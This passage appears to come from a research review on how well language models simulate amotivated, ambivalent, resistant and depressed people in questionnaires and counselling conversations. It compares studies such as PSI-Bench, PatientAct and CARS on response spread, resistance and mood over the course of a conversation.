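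One detail does offer some support for the idea that GPT-4o has trouble simulating a lack of effort. Four of the items, including one about thinking of other things while the teacher is talking, run in the opposite direction from the rest, so students who work hard should tend to disagree with them. Claude's and Gemini's answers to these four items did move in the opposite direction from their answers to the others. GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral failed to connect the four items with the study habits they were supposed to measure. This may be a failure to simulate inattentive students or a failure to cope with reversed wording, which also confuses people. The four amotivation items all point the same way, so reversed wording isn't a problem among them.

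### Work engagement, with real employees for comparison

Both experiments lacked human data, but such data are available for a related subject, work engagement. In spring 2020, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 items in four questionnaires, including a 17-item scale that measures how energetic people feel at work, how proud they are of their work and how absorbed they become in it. Low engagement is not the same as amotivation, because a bored employee who needs the salary still has a reason to work. The data are still useful for testing whether models can simulate people who lack enthusiasm.

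Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer as 100 of these employees. Each persona listed eleven facts, such as age, education, whether the person was a manager, and how relevant recent changes at work had been to them. On the engagement items, the typical model's answers had only 47 percent of the spread of the human answers, so a workforce simulated this way has too few people with very high or very low engagement.

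As with the simulated answers about computers and mobile devices, a narrow range of answers did not usually make the items less consistent with one another. Across all the questionnaires, alpha was higher for the models than for the humans in 79 percent of comparisons. This counts against restricted range as a full explanation of the low amotivation loadings, because a restricted range lowers loadings only if the error stays the same size, and here the error shrank too. Low loadings are also unusual for language models, which typically make items too consistent with one another.

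A plausible factor structure turned out to be easy to produce. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared each model's structure for the engagement scale with the human one, then shuffled the item labels 500 times to see how much similarity would arise by chance. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance, although some of these had similarity scores that psychologists would ordinarily consider respectable. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also built a simple statistical generator, with no language model, that copies the spread and correlations of real answers. Fitted to the employees who were not among the 100, it scored 0.82 for overall similarity to the human data, about the same as the best language model's 0.81. The GPT-4o experiment included no such baseline, so it's hard to know how impressive its CFI of 0.908 is.

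### Agreement, positivity and the middle of the scale

Models that are positive by default might agree too readily with whatever they read. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured this on two questionnaires about change at work, which include statements both for and against change, like the opposing statements in Meyer and colleagues' study. The engagement scale can't be used to measure this because it has no opposing statements. On average, the models agreed more than the employees did by 0.24 human standard deviations, a small difference. The result varied by model, from 0.54 below the human level for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.26 above it for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

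Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) followed up in October with *Probable but Not Valid*, which tested 47 text-generating models, including 11 released since the first audit, and separated statements in favour of change from statements against it. The median shift towards agreement was again small, at 0.21. But compared with the employees, the typical model agreed less with statements in favour of change (by 1.20 standard deviations of the human agreement index) and more with statements against it (by 1.40). On this evidence, the simulated employees were less positive about change than the real ones.

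That probably isn't pessimism either, because the real employees mostly welcomed change and answers nearer the middle of the scale would produce exactly this pattern. The typical model chose the midpoint for 38 percent of its answers, compared with 21 percent for humans, and chose either end of the scale for only 3 percent, compared with 27 percent. An amotivated student has to answer at or near the ends, with a 6 or 7 on items about not caring and a 1 on items about the joy of learning. A model that avoids the ends would make Callum seem only mildly unsure about business studies, and it would also make an enthusiastic student seem less keen.

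The first version of the August audit put GPT-5.4 mini's tendency to agree at 1.29 standard deviations above the human level, but it contained two errors. Its index measured how sharply a person's answers distinguish positive from negative statements, rather than agreement, and the audit scored the model's answers to the negative statements differently from the human answers. Correcting both errors reduces the shift to 0.21. Anyone who cites these audits as evidence of a strong tendency to agree should check which version they have.

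Newer models don't seem to come closer to the human spread of answers. In the October tests, the spread was 46 percent of the human level for the 11 newest models and 56 percent for the older ones. This comparison was exploratory, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also examined the limited variety in models' answers, using 20 repeated responses to the statement "I don't like changes" for each of 30 employees. The models' answers depended heavily on how relevant the persona said recent changes were to them. The average correlation was −0.72, so a person who found the changes irrelevant usually came out as disliking change, whereas the correlation in the full sample of real employees was only −0.14. The models' answers had almost no relation to what the same person had said, with an average correlation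 of 0.05.

One of the 30 was a 29-year-old woman with a degree and a job in services, who rated the changes at her workplace 9 out of 10 for relevance. Her answer of 4 out of 5 showed the strongest dislike of change in the group, and nothing in her profile suggested it. Gemini 3 Flash, which produced the widest variety of answers to this statement, gave her a 2 nineteen times and a 1 once. Many amotivated students must be like this, with good school results, a sensible choice of degree and no idea why they are there. A model that infers a person's attitude from the most suggestive fact in the persona will miss them unless the persona explicitly describes them as amotivated.

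## Ambivalence, resistance and withdrawal in conversation

Denise, the smoker who both wants and doesn't want to quit, would struggle to show her ambivalence on an ordinary questionnaire. She can express it more easily in a conversation with a counsellor, but the counsellor hopes she will quit and encourages only that side of her. A model playing Denise has to keep expressing both sides under that pressure.

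### Ambivalence and the states it resembles

Ambivalence means holding positive and negative evaluations of the same thing at once. An indifferent person has hardly any evaluation of either kind. Neutrality means not taking sides, so a pharmacist who explains nicotine patches without recommending them is neutral, whatever she privately thinks. Resistance is opposition to a counsellor's suggestions or to change, and it needn't involve any inner conflict. Harold, the pessimist, could turn down every exercise his physiotherapist proposes because he is certain that none will help his knee. Denise, who is ambivalent about smoking, might tell her counsellor frankly what she likes and dislikes about it without resisting.

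To measure ambivalence, psychologists ask two questions where an ordinary questionnaire asks one. They ask how positive a person's feelings about smoking are, leaving aside anything negative, and then how negative they are, leaving aside anything positive. Griffin's index, which Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin published in 1995, combines the two ratings. If $P$ is the positive rating and $N$ the negative one, each from 1 to 4, then

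$$\text{ambivalence} = \frac{P+N}{2}-|P-N|$$

The first part measures how strong the feelings are overall, and the second subtracts points when one side outweighs the other. Denise gives smoking 4 on both questions, so she scores 4. Callum, the bored student, has never smoked and doesn't care whether other people do, so he gives it 1 on both questions and scores 1. On a single scale from "dislike" to "like", both might tick the midpoint, and a researcher couldn't tell them apart. Models tend to favour the midpoint anyway, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found, so a simulated Denise who ticks it is no evidence that the model has captured her ambivalence.

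When the negative rating is the smaller of the two, the formula simplifies to $(3N-P)/2$, and when the positive rating is smaller, $P$ and $N$ swap places. An extra point on the weaker side therefore adds 1.5 to the score, while an extra point on the stronger side subtracts 0.5. This makes the index sensitive to the error that a model is most likely to make with Denise. If the model leaves her dislike of smoking at 4 but lowers her liking to 2, her score falls from 4 to 1. Callum also scores 1, so a researcher needs to look at the two ratings as well as the index. The index also can't show whether she feels torn, since some people both like and dislike their job intensely for decades without being troubled by it.

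### Change talk and sustain talk

Counsellors who help people drink less or stop smoking often use motivational interviewing, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed to help clients explore their ambivalence and find their own reasons to change. The counsellor listens for change talk, which is anything the client says in favour of changing, and sustain talk, which is anything in favour of carrying on as before. Denise's remark "I don't want to end up like Dad" is change talk, while "It's the only ten minutes I get" is sustain talk. If she snapped that the counsellor had obviously never smoked, that would be friction between the two of them, which Miller and Rollnick call "discord" and treat separately from sustain talk.

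An ambivalent client usually produces both kinds of talk, but counting them doesn't show whether the client is still ambivalent at the end of the session. Suppose two clients each make ten remarks in favour of quitting and ten against. One makes all the remarks against quitting in the first half hour and all the remarks in favour in the second, as if persuaded. The other mixes the two throughout and still sounds ambivalent at the end.

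### How quickly simulated clients give in

Researchers who build simulated clients often complain that existing ones cooperate too much. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (Heo, Jin and Jo, 2026) makes this criticism of the simulated help-seekers used to test support chatbots, and proposes one with nine adjustable psychological and linguistic features.

Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*. They took 86 clients from AnnoMI, a collection of transcribed demonstration videos in which actors act out counselling sessions about drinking, smoking and similar habits. GPT-4 summarised each client's background, reason for changing, beliefs that stood in the way, and plans they would accept. GPT-3.5 then played the same clients in conversation with a simulated counsellor. GPT-4 also rated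 how receptive every client was to the counsellor, from 1 to 5.

| How the client was produced | Average receptivity | Motivated by turn 20 | Average turns to motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given only the problem | 4.42 | 100% | 6.6 |
| Model given a past session with the same client | 4.08 | 100% | 7.6 |
| Model given a written profile | 4.12 | 96% | 9.8 |
| Model given a profile and a list of possible actions | 3.86 | 94% | 9.9 |
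| Yang and colleagues' framework | 3.32 | 69% | 18.6 |
| Actors in the videos | 3.27 | 48% | 27.6 |

A detailed profile delayed the simulated client's change of mind by only about three turns, while the actors resisted for nearly 28. The simplest simulated clients also varied less in receptivity, with a standard deviation of 0.47 compared with 1.12 for the actors. Yang and colleagues drew their clients from videos that demonstrate good counselling, so real clients with ordinary counsellors may well resist longer than the actors did.

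*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht) draws on 64 text chats in which German trainees counselled a fellow student playing a client, and 74 in which the client was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. Both sets used the same case studies, and a classifier sorted each sentence by its function in the conversation. The students playing clients spent 59 percent of their sentences exploring and clarifying the problem, compared with 45 percent for the model. The model spent 18 percent on solving the problem, compared with 11 percent for the students. The model moved towards solutions mainly in the second half of the chat.

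That difference is direct evidence of goal-directed output, which is hard to see in questionnaire answers. Rudolph and colleagues think it arises because the model quickly discloses the problem in its prompt and then has little left to do except solve it. But the trainees in the two sets of chats were not all from the same course, so some of the difference may come from how they ran the conversation. They used 12 percent of their sentences to steer the conversation with the model, compared with 23 percent when the client was a student.

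Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, call the general pattern "counselor-following". A simulated client resists for a few turns and then goes along with the counsellor's view, so an AI counsellor can earn an inflated score without dealing with the resistance.

### Attempts to make clients resist

Stating in the prompt how receptive the client should be had little effect when Yang and colleagues tested it on four clients. When the prompt with a profile and a list of actions set receptivity at 1, 3 or 5, experts rated the resulting clients 5.0, 4.3 and 5.0, so even clients meant to be as unreceptive as possible came across as completely receptive. The framework's clients scored 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3. The sample was tiny and the experts co-wrote the paper, but generous scoring is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.7 points between the two methods at the lowest setting on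 a five-point scale.

The framework sets the conditions under which the client decides to change, rather than leaving this to the language model's default behaviour. The client starts out seeing no problem, and begins to consider changing only when the counsellor mentions the particular reason that matters to this client. Planning can start only after the counsellor has dealt with the beliefs that stand in the way. For each reply, the program randomly selects an action, such as denying, blaming, hesitating or giving information. The probability of each action is the average of two estimates, one from a language model given the conversation so far, and one from how often AnnoMI clients with similar receptivity took that action at that stage. The close match with the actors in the table is therefore partly built in, because the framework's action frequencies come from the same collection of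 sessions.

Qin and colleagues instead tie resistance to the client's beliefs. Their simulator, CARS, gives each client a set of beliefs of the kind cognitive behavioural therapists look for, such as the belief that trying anything difficult ends in failure. Before each reply, the model checks whether the topic touches one of these beliefs and whether the counsellor's approach seems to confirm it. If so, the client is likely to become defensive or evasive. If the topic touches none of them, the client cooperates by default.

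Qin and colleagues measured resistance as the share of a client's turns that openly showed it. They had 30 clients built to resist, all played by the model DeepSeek-v3.2, talk to 19 AI counsellors, and compared them with ordinary cooperative clients. With MiniMax-M2.5 as the counsellor, the resistant clients showed open resistance in 52 percent of their turns, compared with 10 percent for the ordinary clients. With GPT-5.4, the shares were 26 and 11 percent. With Gemini 3.1, the resistant clients showed open resistance less often than the ordinary ones, in 8 percent of turns compared with 11 percent.

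Qin and colleagues attribute the low figures to the counsellors. They found that when clients resist, general-purpose models in the counsellor role fall back on explaining psychology and asking for information, which gives the client little to object to. But a simulated client that gives in too easily to a fluent counsellor would produce the same low figures, and separating the two explanations would require human clients who faced the same counsellors. The human evidence for CARS consists mainly of ratings by four experts in cognitive behavioural therapy, who scored how well the resistance matched its intended type. Their average scores ranged from 3.37 to 4.05 out of 5, depending on the model behind the client. Transcripts from two outside collections of counselling conversations served as a benchmark for how much concrete detail a conversation contains, not for how often the client resists.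 A share taken over the whole conversation also can't show at which turn a client gave in, although the original complaint was about how quickly clients give in.

*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach and makes resistance depend on trust. Each client starts with a trust level of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. After every exchange, the level moves up or down by a quarter or half a point, depending on how the therapist behaved and what the client is like. Each item in the client's history has a trust threshold, so the client will mention trouble getting out of bed fairly early, but a childhood rejection only when trust is high. If the therapist approaches a sensitive topic too soon, the client feels uncomfortable and may resist in one of seven ways, including very short answers, changing the subject, sarcasm, and agreeing with everything without engaging.

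Sabour and colleagues compared this simulator with three earlier ones, including Yang and colleagues' framework. GPT-4o played all the clients, who had depression or anxiety, for 15 turns each. Raters with a background in psychology then scored 80 of the conversations from 1 to 5 without knowing which simulator had produced them.

| Quality rated | PatientAct | Best earlier simulator | Difference |
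|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 3.82 | 3.15 | 0.67 |
| Behavioural realism | 4.15 | 3.52 | 0.63 |
| Pace of disclosure | 4.15 | 3.65 | 0.50 |
| Coherence | 4.37 | 3.98 | 0.39 |
| Emotional authenticity | 4.15 | 3.83 | 0.32 |

No real clients took part, so these figures measure only plausibility, the easiest standard for a simulation to meet. Trained readers found this simulated client's resistance more believable than the others', but the figures don't show that real clients resist as often or over the same things.

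Raters also disagree about what good resistance looks like. When GPT-5.4 rated the conversations using the same instructions, it gave Yang and colleagues' framework 3.83 for resistance and PatientAct 3.25, almost exactly the reverse of the human ratings. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the framework's resistance is more structured and so easier for a model to recognise. The human raters also gave that framework the lowest score for realism, 2.83, even though its clients had behaved much like the actors in Yang and colleagues' own test. The setting may have been unfair to the framework, because its clients need a counsellor who raises their reason for changing, and Sabour and colleagues had told the therapist not to push for a resolution.

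### Withholding, short answers and leaving

Resistance requires something to oppose, but a client can withdraw without opposing anything. Callum might never argue with a counsellor and instead say "fine" five times, look at his phone and leave. This kind of withdrawal is easy to miss. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that CARS may not cover passive withdrawal and that their measure counts only open resistance.

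Withdrawn clients often keep things to themselves, but Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Share Your Story?*, criticise simulated clients for disclosing their inner states so clearly that the therapist has nothing to uncover. Sabour and colleagues' experiments point to one cause, which is that a simulated client tends to reveal whatever is in its prompt, even if other instructions tell it to be guarded. When they put the client's whole profile in the prompt instead of supplying each item as it became relevant, the rating for resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.78 and the rating for the pace of disclosure fell from 4.15 to 3.40. Keeping the items outside the prompt but removing the trust thresholds also lowered the rating for the pace of disclosure, to 3.22.

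*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar idea to tests of companion chatbots. If a simulated user answers everything, a chatbot can score well by asking many questions without making the user willing to talk. The paper's simulated user therefore has five gates in a fixed order, grouped into three depths of disclosure. At each turn, the chatbot's type of behaviour determines whether the user moves up a gate, and damage to the relationship sends the user back down. The rules for moving up and falling back are deliberately unequal. The paper reports that the gates make the evaluation more reliable than cooperative simulated users do, with stable scores and the same ranking of chatbots.

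Reliability is useful in a test, but it doesn't show that the simulator behaves like real people. Scores could be perfectly stable even if real people opened up in a different order or for different reasons. The design also assumes that the user has something to reveal and will reveal it to anyone who behaves well enough. That suits a frightened client better than Callum, who says little because he has little to say. A gated simulator would treat his short answers as a sign that he was withholding something the right chatbot could draw out.

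Models also struggle to give short answers. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that when students playing clients agreed with something, they often just said so, whereas the model tended to put its agreement inside a longer sentence. Messages averaged 28.6 words in chats with the model and 24.8 in chats between students, counting both trainees' and clients' messages. The gap is small, but the students playing clients were doing a course exercise and had good reason to keep the chat going, so a withdrawn client would probably write much less than they did. Simulated depressed patients also tend to give long replies.

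The last way to withdraw is to leave. Assistant models have little practice at this, since in their usual role the other person decides when the conversation is over. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested whether such models stop at the right time when they play the user. They took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots and checked whether each model produced an end-of-conversation signal at the point where the real person had stopped writing. The measure was the F1 score:

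$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the model's stops that matched a real ending, and recall is the share of real endings at which the model stopped. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 1.38, two small Llama assistants about 3.5, and GPT-4o mini 15.31.

A low score can come from stopping in the wrong places or from rarely stopping, and Naous and colleagues report that the assistants rarely ended the conversation. If all of the models' stops had been correct, GPT-4o's score of 1.38 would mean that it stopped at about 0.7 percent of the real endings, and GPT-4o mini's score would mean about 8 percent. So assistant models playing users do sometimes stop, but far less often than people do, and in this test the more capable GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

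The instructions may have contributed. Naous and colleagues told the models to end the conversation when they believed the user's aim had been met, but people also leave because they are bored, annoyed or short of time. A user with no aim could never meet that condition. A fairer test of withdrawal would be to tell the model that the user it is playing can leave at any time and for any reason, and then see whether that user ever leaves.

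The same researchers trained a small base model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to predict what the user would write next and when they would stop. It scored 63.54 for endings. When it played users who wanted help with maths and coding tasks, its conversations averaged between 2.1 and 6.7 turns depending on the task, whereas GPT-4o's averaged between 4.0 and 5.4. The trained model therefore comes much closer to simulating users who leave early. However, most people in its training data presumably went to ChatGPT because they wanted something, and leaving once they had it doesn't show a loss of interest.

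Two of their other tests are relevant to how easily a simulated user gives in. In one, the assistant didn't answer the user's question and suggested doing something else. GPT-4o, playing the user, stuck to the original question only 71 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the trained model. In the other, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant admitted it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer in 61 percent of cases, which meant returning to the assistant's role. A model that abandons a trivia question this easily is unlikely, when playing Denise, to keep defending her cigarette by the back door to a skilled counsellor.

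In the counselling experiments, the client had few opportunities to leave. Sabour and colleagues ran every session for 15 turns. In one session, Yang and colleagues' simulated client had nothing left to say and filled the last turns with thanks and goodbyes because it could not leave. In Yang and colleagues' own study, a separate model ended the session when the counsellor stopped trying to persuade, when the client agreed to a plan, or after 100 turns. CARS does let a client leave. Its prompt includes a score from 0 to 100 for the client's mood and interest in the conversation, and the client ends the session if the score falls very low. Leaving could represent boredom as well as anger, although the clients' behaviour depends mainly on which of their beliefs the counsellor has touched on.

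Google Research's *ConvApparel* proposes testing simulated users with a deliberately frustrating chatbot, to see whether users trained on conversations with helpful chatbots still behave plausibly with a bad one. A dull counsellor would be a similar test for a withdrawn client. Callum ought to leave that conversation sooner than Joan, who is cheerful and driven and would probably stay to cheer the counsellor up.

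### Refusing without being torn

An instruction to resist supplies only one side of an ambivalent person. If a prompt told a model playing Denise to reject all advice, she would turn down the patches, the quit date and the leaflet, and a trainee counsellor might find her very convincing. But if a researcher then asked how much she likes and dislikes smoking, a model keeping her consistent might well answer 4 for liking and 1 for disliking. Her score on Griffin's index would be −0.5, lower than indifferent Callum's 1, because the instruction would have made her a smoker who dislikes counsellors but is content to smoke.

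Yang and colleagues' profiles are better than this because many of them contain both a reason to change and beliefs that stand in the way. The difficulty is that the two sides appear in sequence. The client denies the problem until the counsellor finds the reason, hesitates until the counsellor has answered the objections, and then makes plans. Denise objects that smoking gives her ten minutes to herself, which would still be true after she agreed to quit. In the framework, however, a belief stops holding the client back once the counsellor has dealt with it, and the client never returns to an earlier stage.

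Yang and colleagues saw no such returns in the AnnoMI sessions, so they had no data for modeling them. They did try a version in which the client could slip back at any turn with a probability of 0.3. This client wavers at random, much as Bang and colleagues' survey respondents did when randomness was increased, whereas in a real person the same two considerations can conflict for years.

PatientAct's clients can be conflicted about the therapist, wanting to be understood but fearing what will happen if they speak. The raters' instructions mention ambivalence only once, in the description of the top score for emotional authenticity. PatientAct improved least on that quality, by 0.32, less than half its gain in resistance. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the score also covers whether emotions are natural and proportionate, and a high average doesn't show how many clients seemed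 ambivalent.

In a separate part of that study, raters read the written profiles before any conversations took place and guessed how each person relates to others. They were right 77.5 percent of the time. In 15 of their 27 mistakes, they took a person who both craves and fears closeness for one who simply avoids it. Both kinds of person visibly withdraw, and the craving is easy to overlook, even in a written profile.

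Researchers could test a simulated client for ambivalence by having the counsellor argue each side in turn. Practitioners of motivational interviewing expect ambivalent clients to defend whichever side the counsellor neglects. If the counsellor tells Denise that she must quit, she should talk about her ten minutes of peace, and if the counsellor says she may as well carry on, she should bring up her father's emphysema. A client that follows the counsellor would agree both times. One instructed to refuse might object both times, like an ambivalent client, but without giving a good reason for either side, or it might happily accept permission to smoke. Asking Denise for the two separate ratings before and after each conversation would show whether she was still ambivalent at the end.

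## Low mood over the course of a conversation

Ruth, the depressed chemistry student, might not resist a counsellor. She could agree that her sleep is a problem, thank the counsellor for listening and go home feeling as low as before. A model playing her has to keep her mood low for the whole conversation without making every message sad.

### Negative messages and lasting low mood

Valence describes one message or moment, whereas a low mood lasts for days or weeks and can include the occasional joke. Emotional inertia is psychologists' term for the tendency of a feeling to carry over from one moment to the next. *Overnight emotional inertia in relation to depressive symptomatology and subjective sleep quality* (Frérart, Bilsen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as typically higher in depression, though *What happens at night?* notes that some studies have not found the link.

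Depressed people's everyday speech can be a mix of positive and negative. In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026) gave phones to 144 German speakers, of whom a third had clinical depression, a third had milder symptoms and a third had never been depressed. Three times a day for two weeks, participants recorded how they felt, how they were coping and a thought that might cheer them up. The clinically depressed group averaged 19.7 negative recordings and 16.9 positive ones, compared with 5.3 and 30.7 for people who had never been depressed. The request for a cheering thought must have raised the positive counts. Even so, a single recording from a depressed person could easily be positive, and the difference between the groups shows only across the two weeks of recordings.

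The same study counted absolutist words, such as "always", "never" and "completely", which Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's *In an Absolute State* had linked to depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. These words made up 2.12 percent of the depressed group's speech and 1.60 percent of the never-depressed group's, though the groups overlapped a good deal. Among people with symptoms, absolutist words were associated with a slightly better mood at the time of speaking but a lower mood 12 to 24 hours later. A model that uses "never" only in Ruth's saddest lines would therefore get this pattern wrong.

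### PSI-Bench

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far of simulated depressed patients with human ones. Of its 1,398 human conversations, 923 are chats from ESConv, in which crowdworkers discussed a personal problem with a trained peer supporter. Another 308 are counselling transcripts from HOPE, and 167 are from AnnoMI, the acted sessions that Yang and colleagues used. The conversations had already been gathered, and a profile of each patient extracted, for Eeyore, a depression simulator.

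Hoang and colleagues had seven models play the patients: GPT-4.1 mini and two models each from OpenAI's open gpt-oss family, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each model played patients using two frameworks. Patient-Ψ describes the patient as a set of connected thoughts, beliefs, emotions and behaviours, like those used in cognitive behavioural therapy. Roleplay-doh turns experts' feedback into written rules, and the model checks each reply against them and revises it to fit. In all 14 combinations of model and framework, gpt-oss-20b played the therapist, and the patient had at most 16 turns.

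A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then gave every patient message two labels, whether a human or a model had written it. One was for valence (positive, negative or neutral). The other was for progress in therapy:

- problem: distressed, stuck or complaining, without insight
- transition: beginning to reflect or consider alternatives
- change: new insight, acceptance, hope or active planning
- filler: small talk and procedural replies

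At each of the first 16 turns, more than 40 percent of human patients were at the problem stage, though not necessarily the same patients each time. Most simulated patients also started at that stage, but by about turn 3 they were moving quickly into transition and change.

Valence followed a similar course. Simulated patients were mostly negative in their opening messages, but the share of positive messages was rising fast by the fourth turn. Human patients were less negative at the start and less positive later. Between 30 and 50 percent of them were neutral at any given turn, while the simulated patients wrote almost nothing neutral or procedural after their first message. In an average over the whole conversation, the simulated patients' extra negativity at the start could cancel out their extra positivity at the end.

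That may be why studies of average valence give unclear answers. *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared videos of cognitive behavioural therapy with sessions written by a model. The results for clients' average valence were mixed, but the ups and downs of real and simulated clients were only weakly correlated. The ups and downs of different real clients were also weakly correlated, so a model has no single human pattern to copy.

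### Length, repetition and hesitation

Earlier research links depression with short utterances, repetition, hesitation and certain kinds of words, all of which a program can count. The table compares the human patients in PSI-Bench with the range across the 14 simulated sets.

| Feature | Human patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
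| Variety of vocabulary, average | 66 | 58 to 118 |
| Variety of vocabulary, standard deviation | 24 | 7 to 10 |
| Hesitations and fillers per 1,000 tokens | 11.0 | 0.03 to 11.5 |
| Absolutist words per 1,000 tokens | 8.5 | 2.7 to 8.9 |
| Depressive words per 1,000 tokens | 4.2 | 2.1 to 4.6 |

The most obvious failure is that simulated patients write too much. When a counsellor asks Ruth how her week has been, she might answer in a line. Even the tersest simulated patients wrote three and a half times as much per message as the humans, and the wordiest wrote more than 17 times as much, at 319 words.

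The vocabulary score is the average number of words a patient says before the proportion of distinct words falls to 0.72, so repetition lowers it. Most simulated patients repeated themselves too little, but Llama 3.1 8B's average score was close to the human average in one framework and below it in the other. In every simulated set, scores varied far less between patients than they did among the humans. Some of the human variation is probably noise, because a score based on a few hundred words is less stable than one based on several thousand.

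The last three rows are what Hoang and colleagues call linguistic markers of depression. Simulated patients used markers less densely than humans, yet in most sets well over half of their messages contained at least one, compared with 34 percent of human messages. Hoang and colleagues interpret this as repeated signalling of depression, but length alone nearly accounts for it. If markers fall at random at a rate of $r$ per word, the chance that a message of $n$ words contains at least one is

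$$P = 1-(1-r)^n$$

For the human patients, $r$ is 0.0236 and $n$ is 18, which gives 35 percent of messages containing a marker. For gpt-oss-120b in Patient-Ψ, $r$ is 0.0141 and $n$ is 121, which gives 82 percent, close to the actual 84. If gpt-oss-120b kept the same density but its messages were as short as the human ones, about 23 percent of them would contain a marker.

Hesitations can also be unconvincing even when their overall rate matches that of humans. Qwen3 in Patient-Ψ used phrases such as "um" and "you know" about as often per word as humans did, but 80 percent of its messages contained at least one, compared with 16 percent of human messages. The word lists are also crude. The depressive list includes "close" and "leave", so a patient who mentions leaving for work adds to the count.

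### What mental health professionals noticed

Twenty mental health professionals, mostly psychologists and social workers, checked the results. They worked in groups of five, and Hoang and colleagues took each group's majority view. The automatic labels for progress in therapy matched the majority view on 80 percent of messages, and the labels for valence matched it on 85 percent. The professionals agreed with one another only moderately, so some messages are probably hard for anyone to classify.

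The professionals also read pairs of simulated conversations based on the same patient, with a human conversation for reference, and chose the more realistic one. In 92 percent of pairs, they preferred the one from the simulator that PSI-Bench ranked higher. The two simulators were always at least four places apart in a ranking of 14, which made the choice easier. The professionals saw only the first three patient messages of each conversation, so their choices support the ranking but can't confirm what happened to patients' moods between turns 4 and 16.

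Their comments are more useful here than their votes. They described the less realistic patients as too polished and self-aware, with sophisticated vocabulary and little hesitation, and said that some proposed ways of coping far too early. One wrote that a simulated patient seemed to be "solving everything without any help". The more realistic patients were briefer and less certain, and sometimes corrected themselves. These complaints are about coherence and goals as much as cheerfulness, so most of them could apply even to a patient who sounded miserable in every line.

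### Larger models

Larger models did not reliably score better overall. The smaller gpt-oss beat the larger one in both frameworks, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested, achieved the best result. Hoang and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that larger models write patients who are too coherent and self-aware, and so sound more like therapists.

The separate scores fit the hypothesis only in part. The overall score averages five measures, and the larger gpt-oss model did worse than the smaller one mainly on length and variety of vocabulary. In both frameworks, it was slightly closer to the humans on progress in therapy and valence, the two measures that follow a patient through the conversation. With Llama, the smaller model did better on these two measures in Patient-Ψ and the larger one did better in Roleplay-doh. The evidence that larger models make patients wordier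 is therefore clearer than the evidence that they make patients recover faster. None of the seven models was among the strongest available in 2026, so how those would do is unknown.

### The human patients and the model therapist

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weaker because the human conversations were acted or crowdsourced and a model played the therapist.

Actors in training videos have a script or a teaching point, and crowdworkers may be recounting a problem that is mostly over, so people in either group need not be depressed. *Empath* (2026) studied real conversations about grief between Black texters and an American crisis text line. It found that the texters' distress persisted but that they moved gradually towards hope, in different ways. This supports the slow pace of change that PSI-Bench found in humans, although grief and depression are different conditions.

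The therapist's questions are a bigger worry. Hoang and colleagues print the openings of four simulated conversations, and in three of them the therapist asks within its first three messages what might help or which moments bring relief. It asks one patient, who fears losing her children, to picture a small step towards feeling more grounded, and she suggests taking a few minutes each day to breathe. The classifier could reasonably count her answer as progress, but a real patient might have answered similarly. The results were much the same when a second model, trained on psychotherapists' preferences, played the therapist. This rules out a quirk of gpt-oss-20b as the explanation, but the results could still reflect a tendency that model therapists share.

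Long messages may also add to the apparent progress. A 120-word message from a patient can include a complaint, a reflection and a plan, but the classifier assigns only one label to the whole message. A short reply such as "Dunno, tired" contains less to classify.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* that mood does not have to lift quickly. They compared ten collections of counselling conversations, again with ESConv as the main human reference. In ESConv, 95 percent of clients began negative and 67 percent ended positive. The first clearly positive message came a little past the midpoint on average, so the human clients' mood also improved, but later. Gratitude counted as positive and was these clients' most common emotion after neutral, so some of the positive endings may be little more than polite thanks.

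In several simulated collections, conversations ended positive more often than this, 78 to 88 percent of the time. But in two sets that Gong and colleagues generated themselves, with one model as client and another as counsellor, only 7 and 20 percent did. They prompted the client to question suggestions and stay with the emotion, and the counsellor to hold back advice and reassurance early on. Simulated clients can evidently stay in a low mood when both roles are prompted in ways that support it.

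But the simulated clients stayed low in an unnatural way. In 57 and 44 percent of these conversations, the client's valence never changed, compared with under 1 percent in ESConv. The human supporter's emotional tone also predicted the client's next state better than the counsellor's tone did in any of the eight simulated collections. A depressed person can stay low while individual remarks still hurt or help a little, but instructing a model to stay sad doesn't produce this pattern.

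### Why clinicians rate some simulated patients as realistic

Clinicians in other studies have judged simulated patients fairly favorably. For *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) built 12 personas with depression ranging from minimal to severe. Each had a life history, a few main symptoms, a style of speaking and sample conversations. Two clinical psychologists who had not helped design the personas talked to all 12 and rated them from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, with an average of 3.92.

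The psychologists rated fluency 4.4 on average and humanness 3.6. Engagement was lowest for the three severely depressed personas, at 3.3. Wang, Perez and colleagues point out that severely depressed people engage less, so a low score may mean that the portrayal was accurate. It still lowers the overall average of 3.92, which makes that average hard to interpret as a measure of realism.
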